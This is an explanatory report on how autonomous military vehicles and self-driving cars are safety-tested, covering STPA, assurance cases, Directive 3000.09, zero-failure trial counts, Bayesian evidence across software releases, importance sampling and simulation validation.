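System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backward from an accident to its causes. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in a 2018 handbook. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram what controls what, including the people. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for circumstances that could cause those unsafe actions.

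According to the guidebook, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which can occur when the truck hands control to its operator. The truck may fail to hand over when it meets a road crew it cannot interpret. It may hand over while the operator is busy steering another truck. It may hand over too late, after it has entered the single open lane. Or the operator's control may end too soon, before the truck has cleared the roadworks.

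The last step is to explain how each could happen. The truck might hand over to a busy operator because its software treats anyone who answered the last request as free for the next one. No part has broken, so an engineer who looked only for component failures would probably miss the problem. The analysis leads to a rule that the truck must stay parked until the operator confirms she has taken over, and to a test in which three trucks request help within a minute.

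The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun its flight tests. The team found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person might have been unsafe.

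This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had left gaps, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because a second team of experts might have found many of the same problems with a different technique. The results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can show the buyer that the truck needs a handover claim but cannot supply the 95% threshold.

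### A small assurance case

Once engineers have the claims, they write an assurance case, which is an argument for why a particular body of evidence supports them. They break each broad claim into narrower ones until they have evidence for each. Farrell and colleagues describe an assurance case for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and avoids obstacles. Its engineers broke the mission down with Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming such arguments. They verified aspects of the complete control loop and the neural networks that interpret the sonar.

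A small case for the example truck could start with the claim that release 12 of the software meets the harm threshold when a transport unit uses it within the envelope. The evidence is a log of test missions without a harmful failure, long enough to give 95% confidence. The argument is that the test trucks ran release 12, the test routes had the same mix of mud, slopes and traffic as the unit's own, ordinary transport soldiers each supervised four trucks, and the test staff would have recorded any harmful failure. If any of these statements is false, the claim may lack support even if the testers followed their whole plan.

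The software release schedule makes it especially hard to keep the claim's statement about the version true. Release 13 arrives after 400 missions with release 12. Testers can combine results from several releases only if they can argue that the changes did not affect the claim. The guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical code so that changes elsewhere need only limited tests. But somebody has to decide what is critical. A new layout for the operator's screen doesn't change the driving code, but it could slow her response to a truck that needs help, so the handover claim would need new evidence.

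At a minimum, testers need to know what has changed. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help testers trace a change, but they cannot show that the change was harmless.

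ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum also requires officials to use test results that another agency has cleared. Reusing earlier evidence saves time when nothing relevant has changed. With software that learned from data, however, testers may need a new test to find out whether a change has created a risk.

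Test conditions can also differ from the conditions of use. A truck that passed on a dry track in August may slide in November mud. Simulated conditions need the same scrutiny. Farrell and colleagues describe another case, in which engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that captures space debris, including requirements for the choice of grasping point and the force applied. Some requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed limits in the hardware.

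The users may differ too, as when the maker's engineers each supervise one truck in the test and a tired corporal later supervises four.

Engineers call such possibilities "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. They should list defeaters before the test, while they can still change the routes or recruit different operators. A full assurance case takes a lot of work to maintain, and it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The people who write it may also want the truck approved, so an independent reviewer should look for defeaters they missed.

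### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on testing autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only the targets an operator has selected. It does not cover an unarmed supply truck, but the guidebook, which reprints the directive's testing clauses, recommends the same principles for all autonomous systems.

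Those clauses require rigorous verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. This work must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions and is hard to predict from the separate parts. Testers must repeatedly probe the weapon's resistance to cyberattack, check that any AI is as robust as its design requirements specify, and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy software on new input data.

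The directive also covers changes after the first operational test. Testers must check that new software has not degraded critical safety features, and identify any new operating states, such as a new mode for searching an area. The Pentagon's operational test director can order tests of each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. These rules sensibly guard against relying on evidence from an old version, but several depend on the test director's office, which lost most of its posts in 2025.

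The clauses contain no numerical thresholds, so "rigorous", "realistic" and "sufficient confidence" are as vague as "complex terrain" until a programme defines them through its own claims. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, since no single failure rate would suit both a ship's missile defences and a small drone. The 2023 directive requires developmental and operational tests of weapons that contain AI but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

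A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October, about a month after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on the safety case, an assurance case about safety. Its Defence Standard 00-56 has long called for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. For a tester, the main practical difference is that the British standard calls for a written argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim, while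 the American testing clauses list activities and leave each programme to explain why the results are enough.

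## Working out how many trials a claim needs

The example truck's harm claim sets a limit of one harmful failure per 1,000 missions, with 95% confidence. A short calculation gives the number of test missions needed to support that claim.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a truck fails on a fraction p of its missions. The chance that it completes one mission without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance that it completes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A truck that fails once in 1,000 missions would get through 100 of them cleanly about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 tells the testers very little. They need a run so long that a truck at the limit would rarely manage it. If C is the confidence they want, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

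(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest number of missions, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, n is 2,995 missions without a harmful failure, which would take 30 weeks at 100 missions a week. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3 divided by p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

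Failures during the test raise the number of missions needed, to about 4,740 with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The testers have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they plan for none, see one and then extend the test to 4,740 missions, a truck whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has had two chances to pass.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good trucks. A truck that fails once in 2,000 missions fails half as often as the buyer allows, but it would be rejected by the 2,995-mission test 78% of the time. A truck that fails once in 10,000 missions would pass 74% of the time, or 92% of the time if the plan allowed one failure in 4,740 missions. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a truck far better than the claim or a longer test that allows a failure.

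The same formula gives the smallest test for each of the truck's five claims:

| Claim | Highest failure rate allowed | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.1% | 2,995 missions |
| Delivery | 10% | 29 missions |
| People in the road | 0.1% | 2,995 encounters |
| Leaving the envelope | 1% | 299 occasions |
| Handover | 5% | 59 requests |

Four weeks is more than enough to test the delivery claim. In 400 missions, the testers could accept more than 25 late loads and still support the claim with 95% confidence. They can also stage the handovers, the sudden dusk and a dummy stepping into the road. If a dummy steps in front of each truck every five minutes, two trucks on a closed track would finish 2,995 encounters in a little over three 40-hour weeks. The harm claim is harder to test because it covers whatever goes wrong on an ordinary mission, which nobody can stage in advance.

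### What a four-week release cycle allows

If testers have to start collecting evidence again with each release, they have only 400 missions. Solving the formula for p instead of n shows that 400 missions without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.75%, or one mission in 134. That is over seven times the permitted rate. A truck that fails once in 500 missions, twice the permitted rate, would complete all 400 without a failure 45% of the time.

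In general, the lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate for a release is about 3 divided by the number of trials they can run before the next one. This assumes no failures, and a single failure in the 400 missions raises the bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%. Before signing a contract, an official can use the weekly number of trials and the time between releases to check whether testers could demonstrate that the system meets the failure limit.

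To close the gap by testing alone, the example programme would need about 750 missions a week, or 30 weeks between releases. Even 80% confidence would take 1,609 missions, which is four releases' worth. A smaller operating envelope does not change the number of missions needed, because the formula contains only the claimed failure rate and the confidence. It can, however, make failures rarer and the test missions easier to match to real ones.

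### When the count misleads

The formula assumes that the test missions resemble the missions in use, that the result of one mission does not depend on another, and that the truck stays the same throughout.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the trials resemble real use. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each combination of conditions, even without an enemy trying to create difficult ones. They conclude that statistical sampling will not work for such systems. That conclusion is more convincing for a machine in combat, but it seems too pessimistic for a truck on mapped roads, because the buyer can take the mix of routes and weather from a transport unit's records.

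If the test missions don't match the real ones, a truck can pass the test and still exceed the failure limit in use. Suppose the truck has a harmful failure on one in 200 muddy missions and one in 5,000 dry ones. If 2% of the test missions are muddy, it has a 41% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a harmful failure. A unit that drives through mud on 30% of its missions would have a harmful failure about once in 610 missions, which is well over the limit.

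Independence fails when one cause affects many missions. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. Four trucks that meet low sun on the same bend on the same morning may all detect a pedestrian or all miss her, so they count as closer to one trial than four. If the route alone decided the result, 2,995 missions over 50 routes would be only 50 trials and would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. Missions that share an operator are linked in a similar way. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops methods that do not assume independence and give deliberately pessimistic results when tests may be correlated. A simpler protection is to spread the missions over more routes, days and crews.

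The truck can change even when its software does not, as tyres wear, lenses get scratched and maps go out of date. Detecting these changes in service is a separate task from working out how many trials are needed initially.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion

The truck's target is modest by aviation standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic in the early 1990s to software in aircraft and nuclear plants. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

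Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In the data they used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

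The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people make similar mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Two pedestrian detectors on a truck could also fail together if they were trained on the same images.

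Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for a thousand hours without failure can give it only even odds of surviving the next thousand. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

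Testers can still measure ordinary reliability. Butler and Finelli class failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour as moderate. If a mission lasts two hours, the truck's limit is about one failure in 2,000 hours, near the easier end of that range to test, so testers could demonstrate that the truck meets it in 30 weeks if the software didn't change. Extrapolating from past repairs is also easier to justify at this level, and the Department of Defense guidebook includes performance growth curves among its methods.

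There are exceptions even at the high end. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could reach the aviation target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems would qualify. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worried that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss the cases where they could quantify it.

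Armed forces already rely on analysis as well as tests when they field explosives. As Sparrow and colleagues note, analysts first put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough trials to confirm such figures. They propose a similar assurance argument for autonomy. The comparison is limited because the chemistry of an explosive is much better understood than the inside of a trained neural network. Simulating rare events may supply part of the missing evidence, if testers can show that the simulation matches reality.

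### Driverless cars and the miles they needed

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% better than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because it is much harder to tell two similar rates apart.

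Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing a claim about them takes far fewer miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has now driven enough to settle several such claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an early comparison that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than a human benchmark, over 7.1 million miles without a human driver.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, to the end of January 2025, with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed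 (76% to 98%). The additional miles also let the researchers reach a conclusion about serious injuries, and they found no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo counts that paper among its own research, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the crash reports that American regulators require. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's with human drivers' in the same cities. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 they found the following:

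| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is clear, but the last two rows are uncertain. Three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under half the human rate to nearly four times it. Kusano and colleagues found a significant reduction in cyclist injuries, but they had more miles and counted crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the same distance, so this is very weak evidence about deaths.

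The human baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. And 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the two groups drove in different places. Insurance data have other weaknesses, but they also favor Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But most of this evidence comes from overlapping periods of the same company's driving, so the studies serve more as a check on each other's methods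 than as a source of new miles.

Waymo reports that the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost the distance in RAND's calculation. That does not complete RAND's test, which requires no deaths over that distance and assumes that the cars don't change. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes. It pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics.

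Even this fleet therefore has a smaller version of the truck's problem. Waymo added about 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it changed its software monthly, a month without a serious-injury crash would show a rate below about 0.19 per million miles, just under Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. To show that one release had a lower fatal-crash rate than the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo would need to run that release for eight or nine months without a fatal crash. Waymo approves new releases through a separate safety case and later uses the crash record to check that the approval process works.

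The cars also drove most of those miles after entering service, exposing the public to whatever risk there was. A company can gather evidence that way if it has good reason to think the first version is safe enough. An army with a few dozen trucks would need equally good reason and would learn much more slowly.

### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Restarting the count with every release is usually too strict, since release 13 of the truck's software probably shares most of its behaviour with release 12. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give partial credit for missions run on earlier releases. She begins with a range of possible failure rates, each weighted by how plausible it seems, and adjusts the weights as results come in. If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she needs 2,994 failure-free missions instead of 2,995. Any larger saving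 comes from basing the starting weights on what she already knows about earlier releases.

One simple approach is to keep a fixed share of the accumulated evidence at each update. If every mission is clean and the assessor keeps half, she has 400 missions' worth after the first release, 600 after the second and 700 after the third. The total never reaches 800, so she can never show a failure rate below about 0.37%. To reach the truck's target, she would have to keep at least 87% at each update. If she kept 90%, she would reach it during the fourteenth release, a little over a year in. After that, each release could meet the claim within its own four weeks, as long as the record stayed clean.

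The 90% is a judgement about how similar two releases are, and no formula supplies it. A small edit to the code or the training data can change the driving a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic starting point consistent with them. Researchers have used it to carry evidence over to a replacement system, or to the same system in a new environment, when there is reason to believe it is "no worse" than before. Someone still has to justify that assumption, but it is weaker than assuming similarity, because the new release may differ as long as it hasn't deteriorated.

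The conclusion an assessor can draw from clean missions depends heavily on that belief. As a rough example, suppose a sound release fails once in 5,000 missions and a bad update raises the rate to three in 1,000. If one update in 50 is bad, then after 400 clean missions the chance that the current release is bad falls below 1%, and the assessor can reasonably accept the release. If one update in five is bad, the chance after the same 400 missions is still about 7.5%, which is too high for a claim that needs 95% confidence.

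The programme's history doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, because the zero-failure formula applies to updates as well as missions. Twelve good updates in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 22% of updates are bad. Even that limit assumes the testers would have noticed a bad update, which 400 missions cannot guarantee. So the argument that release 13 is no worse has to rest mainly on what the engineers changed. Smaller updates make that argument easier to support, but splitting the same work into more updates creates more chances for a mistake.

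## Choosing test conditions and using simulation

Besides deciding how many missions to run, testers have to choose the conditions for them. Suppose twenty conditions affect the example truck, such as light, rain, mud, slope and traffic, and each has four levels. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. The Department of Defense estimates that a real autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

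With 400 missions per release, the testers have to choose whether to cover as many combinations of conditions as possible, measure how much each condition matters, or look for the conditions that make the truck fail. None of these directly gives the failure rate in use.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most faults appear when only two or three conditions coincide. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, such as heavy rain on a steep slope, for a total of only 3,040 pairs of values. A single mission sets all twenty conditions, so it covers 190 of those pairs of values. Sixteen missions would be enough if they never repeated a pair. Some repetition is unavoidable, so planning software typically produces a few dozen missions, which the truck could complete within a week. Covering the 72,960 triples of values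 would probably take a few hundred missions, or much of a four-week release.

If the truck completes the list without a failure, testers can conclude that no pair of the listed values causes a failure every time it occurs. They would probably miss a pair that causes a failure one time in twenty. They might also miss a fault that needs three particular values, because those values have roughly an even chance of appearing together in 40 missions. The list also leaves out any condition that nobody thought of. If the four levels of light are noon, overcast, dusk and night, the truck may never face a low sun.

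The share of test missions that fail is not the failure rate in use, because the test list counts rare conditions, such as storms, as heavily as ordinary ones.

### Measuring the effect of each condition

A designed experiment varies several conditions together, in a planned pattern, so that testers can estimate the effect of each. Suppose they measure how far away the truck detects a person:

| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
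|---|---|---|
| Noon | 60 metres | 57 metres |
| Low sun | 50 metres | 25 metres |

A tester who changed one condition at a time would find that a dirty lens reduces the detection distance by 3 metres and low sun reduces it by 10, and would expect the truck to detect a person at 47 metres with both. With both, the truck detects a person at only 25 metres, but it needs just over 30 metres to stop. Testers would find this problem only by testing the two conditions together. Running the four combinations in random order also keeps testers from mistaking a change in the weather for an effect of the lens.

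The design is efficient because each trial counts toward both comparisons. If testers divide 80 trials equally among the four combinations, they can compare 40 clean-lens trials with 40 dirty-lens ones, and use the same 80 to compare noon with low sun. When there are too many conditions to run every combination, they run a carefully chosen fraction and follow up on the conditions that seem to matter.

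This works best for outcomes testers can measure on every trial, such as distance or delay. If the outcome is a rare crash, both groups may have none, and testers learn very little from comparing them. Testers also have to assume that the truck behaves fairly smoothly between the levels they tried. That assumption is safer for brakes than for learned software. A detector that works with the sun at 5 and 10 degrees above the horizon could still fail at 7 degrees.

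### Searching for failures

An automated search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. In a simulator, it might lower the sun and move the pedestrian closer in small steps until the truck barely stops in time. The guidebook describes tools that look for outliers and for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Testers can then run their limited live missions near those boundaries.

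In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained a program to create difficult conditions for a simulated self-driving car. The program learned to fill the scene with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and left it stationary in the middle of a drive. This result is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show how often the car would stop on real roads, and dense fog may lie outside the conditions the car is designed to handle. One way to keep a search realistic is to start from real accidents, as in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025).

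If a search for failures produces 300 in 1,000 runs, the 30% rate depends on how well the search finds failures as well as how prone the truck is to them. If the search finds none, the truck may still fail in conditions the search missed.

The same caution applies when people deliberately choose difficult cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving test that outsiders could give to any self-driving car. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the team gave it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. The program passed on 6 of 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it had a collision in 26 of 33 cases. That is clearly bad, but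 it doesn't mean the program would hit 79% of such pedestrians, because the team sampled high-risk cases most heavily and omitted trivial ones.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Liu and colleagues certify a skill with 95% confidence if the car avoids a collision in every sampled case. To get that figure, they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and in their worked example they set the chance of a hidden failure among those similar cases to zero. That assumption needs separate evidence when the software is learned.

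### Importance sampling

Testers can estimate a failure rate with a search-like method if they track how much they have changed the probabilities of events. Importance sampling does this by making a dangerous event more common in simulation, then giving each resulting failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose an oncoming vehicle swerves into the example truck's path on 1 mission in 1,000, and the truck hits it in 5% of those cases. If nothing else causes a harmful failure, the true harmful failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 missions. The testers don't know the 5% figure and want to estimate the harmful failure rate from 10,000 simulated missions.

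In a plain simulation, they would expect only ten swerves and half a failure, so they would most likely see no failures at all. They therefore change the simulator so that a vehicle swerves on half of all missions. The truck now faces about 5,000 swerves and hits about 250 vehicles. Since swerves are 500 times as common as they should be, each failure counts as only 1/500 of one:

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
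|---|---|---|
| Simulated missions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a swerve | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Expected swerves | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 250 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Expected weighted failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Both methods are right on average, but importance sampling is far more precise. With about 250 failures, the testers can estimate the failure rate to within about 12%. A plain simulation would need about 5 million missions to do as well, 500 times as many as importance sampling.

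Weighting can also make the estimate less reliable. Missions without a swerve are now half as common in the tests as in real use, so a failure on one of them counts double. A single such failure would add 1 in 5,000 to the estimate, four times the rate that swerves alone produce. If testers boost the wrong event, a few heavily weighted, unexpected failures can dominate the result, so testers should still include plenty of ordinary missions.

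The calculation also assumes the swerve rate is correct, and running another million simulated missions would not reveal an error in it. If drivers near the unit's depot actually swerve on 1 mission in 200, the truck will fail about once in 4,000 missions, five times as often as estimated.

### Faster tests of self-driving cars

In real traffic, many vehicles make choices several times a second, so testers need a way to decide which choices to make more dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained AI-controlled vehicles to make that decision. They drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

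Researchers have since extended the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the simulated surroundings to suit the car under test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) measures the gain from importance sampling on a simple braking problem with one car following another. Its results imply that cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many runs with plain sampling, but only about ten times as many with importance sampling. However, two simplified vehicles in a line are much easier to model than a city street.

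The Michigan study uses the method for an external test of the driving program Autoware.Universe. At each moment, the simulator picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. To weight the result, it divides each altered choice's natural probability by its boosted probability, then multiplies these ratios together over the whole drive. Liu and colleagues estimated that the program would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. The test also exposed a fault that made the program stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed the fault.

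Autoware.Universe was so unsafe, though, that testing it hardly required a faster method. A plain simulation would have produced about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. The speed-up matters for a car that drives as safely as a person, which would take 33 million miles to crash that many times. The result shows that outsiders can carry out the whole procedure on a driving program they treat as a black box, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate would be accurate for a car good enough to approve.

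Accuracy also depends on the simulated human drivers. In the simulation they crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is encouraging, but it results partly from Liu and colleagues adjusting the frequency of human errors to make the mix of crashes resemble the real one. The simulation represents those errors by making vehicles sometimes ignore one of their six nearest neighbours. The team had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. Track tests with two real cars were meant to demonstrate feasibility, so they don't confirm the simulated crash rate.

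*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies similar weaknesses in other simulations of dangerous traffic. The simulated drivers may behave unlike people, their vehicles may move unrealistically, and the mix of situations may differ from that on real roads. The paper proposes retrieving records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated vehicles. This should make individual crashes more believable, but the mix of situations could still be wrong if crash records omit near misses in which a human driver braked in time.

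### Live, virtual and constructive testing

A test can combine real and simulated elements. In military usage, "live" testing uses real people and equipment in real places. In "virtual" simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, while in "constructive" simulation the people are simulated too. A test of the example truck might use all three: one real truck drives around a track, its operator also supervises three simulated trucks on her screen, and software generates an enemy unit that jams the radio link. Testers can then study a busy operator under attack without buying four trucks or jamming real radios.

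The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live components as the system matures. Adding them gradually also helps engineers find where a simulation goes wrong. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four versions of the same test for a small indoor vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner: one entirely in software, one with the physical vehicle in the loop, one in mixed reality and one fully real. Comparing them lets engineers separate errors in how the vehicle moves from errors in what it perceives.

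The U.S. Army is building a much larger network. *ATEC accelerating Multi-Domain Operations virtual testing capabilities* (Grubb, 2025) describes a 2023 demonstration that linked more than 60 live systems, virtual assets and constructive simulations across the sites of the Army's test command. It ran seven scenarios covering land, air, space and cyberspace, and analysts could turn raw data into charts in under a minute. The command expects such tests to reduce costs and speed up learning. Both benefits are plausible, especially for finding out whether systems can exchange data. But Grubb gives figures only for size and speed, and none comparing the network's results with those of a fully live test.

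Simulation can also be slow. A constructive test can in principle run much faster than real time, but some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed. At that speed, 10,000 two-hour truck missions would take 100 computers more than eight days. The buyer also needs permission to run the truck's actual driving software in the simulator, because otherwise testers would be examining an imitation of it. According to the guidebook, this permission may have to be written into the contract.

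Digital twins, which GAO wants Pentagon policies to require, are meant to keep the simulation up to date with the real system. A twin of the truck would receive each new software release, along with measurements of worn tyres and ageing brakes. An accurate twin would help testers account for differences between release 12 and release 13. It would not improve the simulated mud, pedestrians or enemy, which have to be modelled from other data.

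### Checking a simulation against live trials

Validating a simulation means checking whether its results are close enough to reality for a stated purpose. Testers should decide on the purpose first, because a simulator good enough to compare two routes may be useless for estimating a crash rate. They should then write down the simulator's predictions, run live trials under the same conditions and compare the two. They should run some trials in ordinary conditions and others near the boundaries where the simulator predicts a sudden change.

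The guidebook tells testers to compare the variability of live and simulated results as well as their means, and to look for patterns in the differences. A simulator can predict the average stopping distance well and still underestimate how often the truck needs much longer to stop. Suppose the average is 14 metres in simulation and 14.1 in live trials on gravel, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is half a metre in simulation and 1.5 metres in the live trials. If the distances follow a bell curve, the truck would need more than 16 metres about once in 30,000 simulated stops, but about once in ten real ones.

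If engineers adjust the simulator to match the live trials, they need new trials to test it, since the old ones can only confirm that it now matches them. They also need to repeat some of this work when the truck or its surroundings change.

Live trials can rarely confirm a very low failure rate, because the zero-failure formula applies to them too, but testers can use them to check the parts of the calculation. In the swerving example, they could stage 300 swerves on a track with a soft dummy vehicle. If the truck hit the dummy 15 times, that would agree with the simulated 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. Even if the swerve rate is exactly right, the overall rate could then be from 1 in 33,000 missions to 1 in 12,500. The simulation's 12% margin of error was narrower because it covered only random variation in the simulated runs.

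Errors in different parts of the simulation can also multiply. If drivers swerve twice as often as the model assumes, and each swerve is twice as likely to end in a collision with the truck, the failure rate is four times the estimate. Sensors are a common source of such errors. A simulated camera with no glare may let the truck detect every pedestrian, while crudely drawn pedestrians may confuse software that recognises real people well. Simulated people also introduce errors, for example when the operator always answers promptly.

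*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "false confidence" and "false alarms" for the two possible results of a mismatch between simulation and reality. False confidence is more dangerous for people on the road, but false alarms also do harm because engineers waste time fixing faults that exist only in the simulator.

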